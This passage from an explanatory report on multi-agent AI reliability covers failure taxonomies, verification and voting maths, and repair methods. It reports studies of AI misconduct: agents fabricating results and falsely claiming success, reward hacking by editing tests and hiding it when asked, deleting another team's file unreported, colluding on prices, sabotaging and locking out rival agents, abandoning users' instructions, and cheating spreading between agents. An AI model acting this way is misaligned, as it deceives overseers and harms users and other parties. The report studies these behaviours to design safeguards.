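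These trajectories came mostly from GPT-4o and other models of its time, so the percentages are unlikely to hold today. They also can't show which modes cause failure, because a mode can be common in successful runs too. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) compared failed and successful runs for several newer models. With Gemini 3 Flash, repeated steps appeared in 71% of failed runs and 59% of successful ones, while incorrect checks appeared in 66% of failed runs and only 14% of successful ones. Repeating steps is often part of exploring a problem and does much less damage than accepting a wrong result.

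Stronger models also seem to fail in fewer ways per attempt. In a December follow-up, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) applied MAST to agents doing IT work such as diagnosing outages. They counted 2.6 failure modes per trajectory for Gemini 3 Flash and 5.3 for the open model GPT-OSS-120B. In GPT-OSS-120B's trajectories, one small mismatch often set off a series of others.

### Early faults and unused evidence

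A failure mode describes what went wrong but not where it started. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced 95 failed runs back to the earliest fault that led to the final failure. Of these runs, 59 came from CaptainAgent, a system in which a manager assembles a group of experts, 29 came from Magentic-One, and seven came from a mixed collection.

In the 88 Magentic-One and CaptainAgent runs, the median fault occurred 18% of the way through. If the risk of a fault were constant throughout a run and a third of all runs succeeded, roughly Magentic-One's rate on GAIA, the median would be about 37%. Faults therefore seem to concentrate near the start, when agents make plans and collect facts. The difference may be partly because an agent often keeps going after a fault, which lengthens the run and so places the fault earlier in it as a percentage.

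The most common fault was making a wrong decision despite having enough information (42%), followed by fabrication (26%), such as when an agent reported a lookup it never did. Misread or dropped observations made up another 11%.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 (88%), no agent acted on it. Usually no agent mentioned the evidence, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on anyway.

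Detecting a problem didn't help much either. An agent or tool flagged one in 29 runs, but none of the responses fully removed the error. Typically the lead agent replanned and changed the next action, but kept the false belief behind it. Going back to a saved state would have been enough to fix the error in only 35 runs. In most of the others, the fault was in the plan or the task description, so the agents would have repeated it.

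A language model did all the study's annotation, and Wang, Wen and colleagues report no check of its agreement with people. The model had been told that every run had failed, which makes warning signs easier to find. The study included no successful runs, so it can't show how often agents ignore contrary evidence and still succeed. Most of the runs were also short. The CaptainAgent runs had a median of nine steps, so a fault 18% of the way through is in about the second step. The runs come from collections published in 2025, before the current models were released.

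### How a fault becomes a failed run

A false fact does the most damage when other steps depend on it, as with company C's incomplete 2024 figure in the electricity example. Wang, Wen and colleagues found that agents reused a false belief or other faulty state in 74 of their 95 runs. Misread observations took a median of 8.5 steps to surface, compared with 5 for fabrications, perhaps because misreadings start from a real source and look more credible.

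Loops often start from a false belief too. In one run that Wang, Wen and colleagues describe, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Each report was consistent with the previous one, and nothing prompted the agent to check who had received the message.

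An agent can also get stuck after it has found the answer. On one HORIZON task, an agent found the total of a canceled order, $365.42, and planned to report it after visiting the video-games page. It kept heading for that page until it reached the 60-step limit, and never gave the answer.

Agents lose track of the goal in several ways. Compaction may drop an instruction, or the model may fail to follow one that is still in its context window. In one HORIZON example, a shopping agent filtered for new items at the start but, after a long search, put a refurbished one in the cart. A team can also lose the goal in the first handoff. In 20% of the CaptainAgent runs, the manager gave its experts a garbled or different task, so they worked on the wrong question from the beginning.

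Agents that stop early have usually accepted something that looks like an answer. A HORIZON agent asked to count a shop's reviews saw "126 records found" on a page about products and answered 126.

False reports of completion are the hardest to notice, because they look like success. In one of the 95 runs, a verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Cemri and colleagues recommend never letting the model declare success without outside evidence, such as an alert that has cleared.

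The harness can produce a false report as well. Wang, Wen and colleagues searched all 58 Magentic-One runs in their source collection and found that a content filter had stopped the lead agent in 26. In 25 of those, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The collection's human annotators had attributed 21 of these failures to an agent other than the lead.

### Where newer models still fail

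Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, but it still occasionally misread nuanced instructions. On an open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize. In June, METR considered it unlikely that the model could fully and reliably automate several-week research projects at leading AI companies.

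According to Newsroom America, METR's November tests asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Judgment errors like these don't fit the pⁿ calculation well. When a program fails a test, the agent can try again, but a badly chosen research question produces no error message. The agent may then carry out every later step correctly and still end up with something nobody needs.

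Models with the best benchmark scores can still fall short on real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of benchmarks.

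## How work is checked and errors are repaired

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes only 37% of 100-step tasks if every mistake is final. Suppose a verifier catches 90% of the mistakes and the agent repairs all of those. One step in a thousand then goes wrong instead of one in a hundred, and the success rate rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90%. In general, if e is the error rate per step and c is the fraction of errors that the team catches and repairs, a task of n steps succeeds with probability

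(1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

For an error rate of 1%, this gives:

| Errors caught and repaired | Success over 100 steps | Success over 500 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 37% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 61% | 8% |
| 90% | 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 99% | 95% |

False alarms do little harm here. If the verifier also rejects 5% of correct steps, the agent needs about 106 attempts to get through 100 steps, and its chance of success stays at about 90%.

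Repeated wrong answers are more dangerous than a single one because each gives the verifier another chance to miss an error. Suppose an agent can't solve a step and submits ten wrong answers in a row, and the verifier independently has a 10% chance of missing each one. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%. An agent that retries until the verifier accepts therefore tends to find the errors the verifier can't detect, so harnesses need a limit on attempts.

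### Voting

If a step has no verifier, the harness can have several agents do it and take the majority answer. With three independent votes, each right 90% of the time, the majority is right with probability

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2%

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, give the general formula. If each of n agents (an odd number) has an error rate of e, the majority is wrong with probability at most

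Σ C(n, j) eʲ (1 − e)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over every j greater than n/2

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j agents from n. Five votes with a 5% error rate bring the error down to about 0.1%.

The formula assumes that the agents' errors are independent. Suppose each agent still errs on 10% of questions, but on half of these all three make the same mistake. The majority is then right only 94.2% of the time, so shared errors remove more than 40% of the gain from voting. If the agents share all their errors, voting gains nothing. In the electricity example, three agents that read company C's report would all return the same 2024 figure without detecting that it leaves out leased buildings.

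Patel and colleagues, at the software company Lyzr, use models from different developers so that their errors vary more. This should help with mistakes that come from the models, but not with those caused by a misleading report. The team also says its system improved reliability 14,700-fold. That figure is a 5% error rate divided by the team's target of 3.4 errors per million, and confirming a rate that low would require checking millions of answers.

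### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied voting to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with D disks takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. Leading models working alone usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks, but beyond that their success rate fell to zero.

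Their system, MAKER, starts new agents for every move. The prompt contains the general strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move. An agent replies with the next move and the new positions, which the harness passes on to the next agents. For each move, the harness collects replies until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes agree with one another (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

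1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

For short replies, the error rate was roughly 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a small lead makes an enormous difference:

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong move | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

MAKER made every move correctly with k = 3 and GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't write out long reasoning first. Some stronger models made fewer errors per move but would have cost thousands of dollars more over the whole puzzle.

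Shared errors were also a danger in MAKER. The error rate rose to around 10% for replies longer than about 700 tokens, and badly formatted replies also tended to be wrong. MAKER therefore discarded replies that were too long or in the wrong format instead of trying to repair them. If errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on one or two moves at most, but this happened much more often when the long and malformed replies were included. Even with the filter, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

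The method depends on tiny steps because two votes count as the same only if they match exactly. If each move is right with probability p, an agent that makes m moves at once gets them all right with probability pᵐ, so long answers rarely match, and the cost of the whole task grows in proportion to 1/pᵐ⁻¹. At 99.9% accuracy per move, giving each agent 1,000 moves would cost about 2.7 times as much as giving it one, and giving it 10,000 would cost about 22,000 times as much.

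Few real tasks fit these conditions. MAKER had no outside check on the moves, so it relied on the right answer being the most common one. A list of disk positions also contains everything the next agent needs, and the prompt supplied the strategy, so the agents never had to plan. Copying an electricity figure from a table is a similar step, but writing a paragraph isn't, because two good paragraphs won't match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues suggest having a model decide whether two answers mean the same thing, but that model could also make mistakes.

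### Strong and weak verifiers

Most teams check work with something other than a vote. The table orders verifiers by how much an acceptance can be trusted:

| Verifier | What acceptance shows | What can still be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proof checker | Every step of the proof follows from the rules | The theorem may not express what the user meant |
| Compiler | The program obeys the rules of its language | Most mistakes in what the program calculates |
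| Tests | The program gives the expected results on the tested inputs | Anything the tests don't cover |
| Comparison with sources | The source contains the claim | The source, or the way the agent uses it |
| Second model with explicit criteria | A model judged that the work meets each criterion | The model's judgment, and anything outside the criteria |
| Second model asked whether the work is good | The work looks plausible to a model | Any plausible mistake |

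A compiler is a more dependable check than tests, but good tests catch more of the errors that matter to users. Teams can use both, and they usually start with the checks that take the least compute.

The weakest kind of verifier is asked only whether the work is good. It tends to approve everything, partly because "good" doesn't describe a condition that the work could fail, and a fluent report with a figure for every company looks good. If the verifier is instead told to open each source, find the figure and note which sites it covers, it can reject an individual company's figure. It also sees the original evidence, whereas a verifier that reads only the draft sees just what the first agent chose to include.

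A reviewer may also share the first agent's preferences and mistakes, especially if both run on the same model. In Epoch AI's November 2026 tests, Hong found that models doing research tasks relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people. Asking such a model whether its draft needs improvement is unlikely to help much.

In the previous round of these tests, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, had GPT-6 Astra run a small experiment on other models. It set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reviewer told to count the runs that hit the limit would probably have noticed the error, but one asked whether the report was good might have missed it.

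Arguments for using verifiers are easier to find than measurements of how much they help. Patel and colleagues cite a system from Omar and colleagues (2025) in which three models criticize one another's answers until they agree, which raised accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 46.9% to 68.2%. But running three models for several rounds takes far more computation than producing a single answer, and the questions have short answers, so the result may not carry over to long tasks. OpenAI's automatic review of agents' actions is closer to agent work, but it helped GPT-6 Astra much less than GPT-5.6 Sol, so a verifier's benefit depends on which errors the agent still makes.

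A verifier can also check the wrong thing. Wang and colleagues recorded an incorrect check in 44 of the 95 failed runs they studied. The underlying fault was a wrong decision in 16 of these, a fabrication in another 16, a garbled handoff in six, a misread observation in four and a defective task description in two. The garbled handoffs had changed the task, so the verifier approved an answer to a question the user hadn't asked. The verifier would have had to trace facts to their sources to catch the fabrications, and it would have needed the user's original request to catch the garbled handoffs.

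### Retrying, going back, replanning and asking

When a verifier rejects something, the simplest repair is to retry. This works well if a server was briefly unavailable or the model made a mistake it makes only occasionally, but badly if the cause is still there, such as a report that the file worker can't read. Passing on the error message or trying another tool makes the second attempt different from the first.

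The harness can also return to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the agent's history, plan and files. For code, this might be an earlier version in Git. Restoring it removes everything the mistake affected, along with any good work done since. Choosing the right checkpoint is difficult. In the runs from the two larger systems that Wang and colleagues studied, a median of 5.5 steps separated the original fault from the visible failure, and the longest gap was 126 steps, so going back one step would usually restore a state that already contained the fault.

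A team has to replan when its plan or a belief behind it is wrong, and the new plan has to correct any mistaken belief. To help with this, the team can record the source of every fact in the ledger, then recheck the facts that the failed step relied on. For example, if the growth figure for company C looks impossible, the lead agent can have a worker reopen both reports and compare which buildings they cover.

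The last option is to ask a person, which makes sense when only the user knows the missing information or when the agents have used up their attempts. A person can also approve an action beforehand, but people approve carelessly when asked too often, so harnesses should request approval only for actions that would be hard or impossible to reverse.

#### Actions that a checkpoint can't undo

Suppose an agent emails a customer the wrong price. The harness can restore the agent's files and history to the moment before it sent the email, but the customer still has the message. The agent can only send a correction, a kind of repair engineers call compensation. Payments, public posts and deletions in someone else's database raise the same problem.

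Restoring a checkpoint can make things worse, because the restored history no longer includes the sent email and the agent may send it again. Wang and colleagues cite work on current checkpoint systems in which restored agents repeated completed actions, including payments.

Ordinary software often prevents duplicate requests with an idempotency key, a unique label that lets a service recognize a request it has already received. But after a restart, a language model generates the request again and may change its wording or details. If the key depends on the request's text, those changes produce a new key, and the service treats the request as new. It seems safer for the harness to create the key from the task and step number, and to keep a log of completed outside actions that a restore can't erase.

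The harness can also delay irreversible steps until the work has been checked. For example, agents can draft all the emails, have a verifier check them, and revise them as often as necessary. A person then approves the batch, and a program sends it once. A mistake found before sending requires only another draft.

#### Which remedies would have reached the faults

For each failed run, the language model that annotated the 95 runs also listed the controls that would have seen the fault and could have acted on it, and chose the most direct one. The most relevant are:

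| Control | Runs it would have reached | Runs where it was most direct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent judge that reads evidence the agents didn't use | 70 (74%) | 11 |
| Task goals and limits fixed at the start | 64 (67%) | 17 |
| Rechecking beliefs against the environment | 41 (43%) | 17 |
| Rules for stalling and stopping | 38 (40%) | 14 |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 36 (38%) | 20 |
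| Human review | 31 (33%) | 0 |
| Tests | 20 (21%) | 8 |
| Checkpoint | 1 (1%) | 0 |

Going back to a saved state would have been enough in 35 runs, but the checkpoint's number is still low, probably because a checkpoint doesn't detect faults. A judge, test or person has to notice the fault before the harness can go back.

Tests would have caught relatively few faults, probably because most runs involved answering questions, and a program can seldom check whether an answer is right. Recording sources was the most common direct remedy because it would have blocked many fabrications. For example, some agents passed a placeholder such as `YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY` to a tool, which reported success. A rule against storing facts without a source would stop an agent from treating that result as a real lookup.

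Wang and colleagues didn't rerun the agents with the controls in place, so these are judgments about what might have worked. The 74% for an independent judge is probably too high, because the annotating model assessed runs already known to have failed, while a judge in a working team would have to assess a run before its outcome was known. In 92 of the runs, no action affected a shared or outside system, so the study also can't show how often agents cause irreparable damage.

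### Passing the check without doing the task

The calculations so far assumed that checks miss errors by chance. An agent can also deliberately pass a check without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. A coding agent asked to make a test pass might repair the program, edit the test, or add a line that returns the expected answer for the test's input, and the test would pass in all three cases.

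Training can encourage this, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior got the work accepted. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, quotes the written reasoning of OpenAI models during training. One passage discusses the option of reading a variable from inside the test and concludes, "This hack can satisfy the test."

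An agent can also pass a test by finding the answer instead of working it out, such as by looking up the published fix for a bug. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this "solution contamination" when the agent uses information that wouldn't be available in the situation the test is meant to imitate. NIST searched transcripts of past tests for such cases and had people confirm the ones it reported, but it warns that the search may have missed others.

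Rates differ greatly between models. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests, which includes a benchmark for cheating on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the average share of runs in which an agent cheated over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports further results:

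| Model | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The four models with open weights scored between 16.6% and 44.1%. Small differences in the table mean little, because the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance.

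Gray Swan also counts behavior other than tampering with a test. In one scenario, the agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The result would have passed a check that measured only free space.

A low cheating rate on one benchmark doesn't guarantee a low rate elsewhere. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents running six leading models that their team would accept any work that passed the visible tests. In the first round, before any agent could see a teammate's work, 33% cheated. The instruction probably contributed, since it described passing the tests as sufficient. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July, reports cheating in all of the institute's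 capability evaluations.

Asking an agent whether it cheated is a poor safeguard. A UK institute tested five leading models on computer-security tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

Better safeguards limit what the agent can reach. The harness can keep the tests in files that the agent can't change, hide some of them from the agent, and run the final check on a clean machine. A separate reviewer can check the finished work and also read the trajectory for signs of cheating. In the electricity example, a check that every company has two figures would accept invented numbers for G. Requiring a source for each number and having a program confirm that the number appears in it would catch most invented numbers, though the program would still accept a real number from the wrong year.

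## What goes wrong between agents

Some failures appear only when agents affect one another. Copies of a model can all make the same bad choice at once, an agent can believe the wrong colleague, and agents with incompatible instructions can wreck each other's work. Cheating can also spread between agents. Much of the evidence comes from experiments that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which nearly all the agents ran on Claude models.

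### Copies that make the same choice

Two agents running the same model differ only in their contexts and harnesses. If those match too, the agents tend to act alike even when they have many options. In an early version of the game-building experiment, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 created a Git branch named `mvp-game-loop`. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer, which computes realistic images by following rays of light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Although the agents could talk to each other, those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

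A repeated branch name does little harm, but repetition does more when agents share something scarce. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up background programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. Asking more often makes sense for a single agent, but if every agent does it, none gains an advantage and the system becomes overloaded.

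Similar agents are also bad at catching each other's mistakes. Like majority voting, their checks miss any error that they all share.

Agents that think alike can also cooperate when they shouldn't, for example by coordinating prices, which benefits sellers but makes customers pay more. Anthropic had three to eight agents with identical costs sell goods, each trying to maximize its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They also matched each other's prices to the penny through the public listings when they had no direct channel.

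These settings were close to a worst case because the agents used the same model and had much the same context. Anthropic expects agents to vary more in real use. It suggests a central forum where agents can agree on rules for shared resources, though this depends on their prompts and how readily the model cooperates. A harness could also make the agents wait a random time before retrying, as computer networks have long done to avoid collisions. The 1,000 agents that Martin describes were also copies of one model, but they had a lead agent and a database for claiming tasks.

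### Believing the wrong source

To test whether agents notice a liar, Anthropic had a listener agent make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it couldn't see. Its information came from four scouts, which were scripts, not language models. Each scout reported on part of that world, such as the speed on one route, and their reports overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered for the decision. The listener got no warning that any source might be unreliable.

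Anthropic compared the listeners with two simple rules. One averages all the reports. The other permanently ignores a scout once two others have contradicted it, for example by reporting a traffic jam where it reported a clear road. As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5's accuracy on the routing decisions stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' fell to 62%. Newer models generally did better.

Lies are fairly easy to detect in this setting because there is only one liar and the honest scouts can contradict it. Two liars telling the same lie could get an honest scout excluded under the second rule.

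### Facts that only one agent has

Agents can also fail by trusting the consensus too much. Psychologists study this in people with hidden-profile tasks, where the facts everyone knows favor a wrong choice and the facts that only single members know reveal the right one. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, give an example in which four agents must choose where to go in an emergency. In shortened form, the facts are:

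| Fact | Who has it |
| --- | --- |
| West City has hotels with supplies; a bridge leads there | All four |
| East Town has shelter and volunteers; a tunnel leads there | All four |
| North Hill has a school without privacy; there is a driveway, but a mudslide blocks the walking trails | All four |
| The river is just below the bridge | Agent 1 |
| A dam upstream is about to release water | Agent 2 |
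| A supply truck was heading for the tunnel | Agent 3 |
| A massive fire blocks the supply truck | Agent 4 |

From the shared facts alone, North Hill looks like the worst option. But the first two private facts together mean the bridge will flood, and the last two suggest the tunnel is blocked, so North Hill is the right choice. Each private fact seems minor without its partner, so an agent has little reason to insist on it.

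On three such tasks, GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly 0.8% of the time before discussion and 23.3% after it, compared with 73.3% when they had all the facts. People scored 12.5%, 38.5% and 60.4% in the same conditions. Discussion therefore closed about half the gap between the first and last scores for people, but less than a third of it for the agents. Over all 65 tasks and 15 models, groups averaged 30.1%, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7%.

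Anthropic ran its own version with newer models, in which groups of four agents chose between two options in areas such as hiring and property. A group succeeded if a majority, meaning at least three agents, voted for the right option. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents succeeded about 85% of the time and the other models' groups 17% to 36%, while a single agent with all the facts came close to 100%. Four agents voting at random would succeed 31% of the time, so most of the models gained little from their discussions.

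The main difficulty seems to be getting agents to share the facts they hold. When Li and colleagues made every agent disclose all its information in its first message, GPT-4.1's score on 18 tasks rose from 3.7% to 92.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%. The agents could therefore use the facts once they had them. Adding an agent that summarized the discussion after each round raised GPT-4.1's score only to 24.1%, since a summary can't include a fact that no agent has mentioned.

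Larger groups generally did worse. Success after discussion was 51.4% with three agents and 2.3% with seven, though groups of six did better than groups of five. But the comparison used different tasks for different group sizes, and most sizes had only five to seven tasks.

A simple discussion format worked well. In each of two rounds, every agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason the current favorite might be wrong. Each agent then summarized the strongest evidence and voted. With this format, GPT-4.1 scored 80.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 72.7% on the same 18 tasks, though the agents still didn't know that their information differed.

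*Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more elaborate remedy, a controller that steers the discussion. After each message, every agent reports how likely it considers each answer. The controller then chooses to challenge the leading answer, ask for a clarification or request a new fact. Challenges and clarifications go to the agent that disagrees most with the group, and requests for facts go to the agent that has spoken least. On tasks like those above, groups with the controller were more accurate than groups that took fixed turns. However, the system tries out every possible next move before choosing one, so each message takes several times as much computation. A statistical guarantee ensures that each move is close to the best available by the controller's own score, but that score doesn't measure whether the group's answer is correct.

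Hidden-profile tasks exaggerate how often consensus misleads. Li and colleagues generated most of theirs with GPT-4.1 and kept only those that GPT-4.1 agents rarely solved on their private information. In ordinary work, the shared facts usually support the right answer. The tasks are also unrealistically easy in one respect, because each agent has so few facts that it can disclose them all. An agent that has read long reports can't do that.

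### Why more suspicion doesn't solve both problems

Making agents more suspicious would help in the scout experiment, where an agent should distrust a source that contradicts the others. It would hurt in a hidden-profile task, because the agent that contradicts the others may be the only one with the decisive fact.

A simple calculation shows the problem. Suppose a fraction f of lone contrary reports are true, and a team believes such reports with probability a, whatever their source. The team judges a report correctly with probability

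af + (1 − a)(1 − f)

If half of these reports are true, the team is right 50% of the time at every level of trust a. If 30% are true, the team does best at a = 0, where it is right 70% of the time but rejects every true report. No single level of trust works well for both true and false reports.

Li and colleagues saw something similar when they instructed one agent in each group of four to argue against the others. GPT-4.1's score rose from 23.3% to 49.2%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 88.9% to 30.6%. Gemini's groups had already been sharing their facts well on these tasks, and the opposition interfered with that.

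Trust therefore has to depend on the source and the evidence. Anthropic points out that courts discount testimony from people with something to gain but still protect a lone witness, and that people who lie risk their reputations. Most agents have no reputation and no memory of their colleagues. It would be reasonable to start by recording each source's past errors and asking a lone dissenter for evidence that another agent can check, but Anthropic hasn't tested such remedies. Mythos 5 did well in both experiments, so better judgment can reduce both failures at once.

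### Agents with incompatible instructions

In another experiment, Anthropic asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same Python program, one in Rust, one in Go and one in TypeScript. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the program ran on a fourth that all three could change. At first, none of them knew about the others. They had four hours, and Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model.

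With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other. They shut down each other's programs, blocked each other's access and disguised their own work. A few reasoned that locking the others out might harm real colleagues, but some of these agents considered it anyway because the alternative was an endless fight.

In some runs, one agent won the conflict by force, locking the others out. In others, all but one gave up, every agent accepted a truce, or the conflict never settled. Truces ended 98% of the runs with Mythos 5. According to the software vendor hyrax.dev, force ended 61% of the runs with Sonnet 4.6 and 60% with Opus 4.6. Dozens of runs with these two models never settled. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

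The 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was. In some of its runs, one agent locked the others out and only later restored their access and negotiated. A more capable agent can win a conflict faster, so skill at carrying out instructions doesn't ensure that it works well with other agents. The agents that reached a truce typically recognized that the others were also following instructions. Many then removed their harmful code, left a written apology and asked for a person to intervene.

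Some Mythos 5 agents instead held a contest to see which language made the program run best. In one run, the Rust agent looked for criteria that seemed neutral but would probably favor Rust. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions. This ended the conflict, but no user had agreed to let a contest decide.

The experiment is artificial because no outcome could satisfy all three instructions and the agents had enough access to lock each other out. But Anthropic based it on behavior it had seen in real use, and two departments could easily give agents contradictory orders. Anthropic calls for training environments that teach agents to get along, and for shared systems designed with agents in mind. A more immediate safeguard would be to prevent agents from removing each other's access and have them stop and ask when someone else keeps changing the same files, though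 the users would still have to decide which language they want.

### How cheating spreads

An agent may cheat on a test on its own, but agents also pick up cheating from each other. Vaid studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for every round it worked, and wrote down each experiment's design and predictions beforehand. Most of the agents, including those in the first-round result above, ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

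Each agent got a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass every test. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if its program returned the wrong answer that the faulty test expected. Teams also shared a record of their members' earlier programs, in which the harness labeled each program "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise.

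In live teams, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Some of this gap could arise because certain problems are easier to cheat on, which would make both the first cheat and later ones more likely. Vaid therefore also planted cheats in the record and varied their number:

| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
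| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

Seeing a single accepted cheat changed the behavior of all three models. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

The record seems to encourage cheating both by showing that the team permits it and by showing how to do it. When one added sentence told agents working alone that programs that pass the visible tests are accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. When an added line said that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway. The rejected programs still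 showed them a method that worked.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw its six neighbors' latest programs without labels. Each network contained one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. On the first of two problems, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so how much cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

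#### A second study with a different ranking

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small open models until they learned to manipulate the program that graded their code. They then gave other agents examples of these models' accepted work. With ten examples from one source, Claude Opus 4.7 copied the cheat in 85% of its submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77% and Claude Opus 5 in 17%, while GPT-5.5 almost never did. In Vaid's experiments, by contrast, the OpenAI models cheated and the Claude model didn't. The two studies used different models and different kinds of cheat, so neither shows that one company's models resist cheating in general. A low rate can also mean that the model didn't understand the trick.

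Hu and colleagues also analyzed when cheating grows as agents learn from each other's accepted work. Suppose a small fraction x of accepted programs are cheats, and the next agent sees k of them. It sees a cheat with probability of about kx and copies it with probability θ. If it solves the task honestly with probability u, cheats make up about kxθ/u of its accepted work. Each step therefore multiplies their share by about

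R = kθ/u

As with an epidemic, cheating grows if R is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. With k = 5 and θ = 10%, R is 2 on a hard task that agents solve honestly 25% of the time, and 0.6 on an easy task that they solve honestly 80% of the time. This fits the experiments, in which honest solutions generally diluted the cheats across the full set of tasks, but cheating persisted in several chains of agents on hard tasks.

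The faulty test helps to explain why Vaid's rates of cheating were so high. No honest program could pass it, so every accepted program that did was a cheat. In ordinary projects, plenty of honest work passes the tests. Most of Vaid's experiments also started from a planted cheat, so they are a better measure of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

#### Warnings, fresh starts and reviews

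A warning from an honest agent helps most if it comes early. When the record didn't label the cheat, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning in the team's chat cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. In a separate experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record had marked it as accepted. Putting a note in the record itself instead of the chat had almost no effect.

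Handing the work to a new agent may limit the effect of an earlier cheat. Within one conversation, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%.

Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and letting honest agents get an acceptance reversed. Hu and colleagues tested code review, either by the agent that writes the final program or by a separate verifier. Both kinds of review let fewer cheats through, but verifiers also rejected some genuine solutions. Agents copy even rejected cheats, so a harness could also remove these from the shared record, which Vaid leaves for future research.

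## When a team does better than one agent, and what it costs

A team can fail in ways that a single agent can't, so it has to bring some benefit to be worth using. That benefit is hard to measure because a team normally uses more computation than a single agent. Five agents that debate a question for two rounds make ten model calls. If they beat a model that answered once, the debate may have helped, but a majority vote over ten answers from a single model might have done as well.

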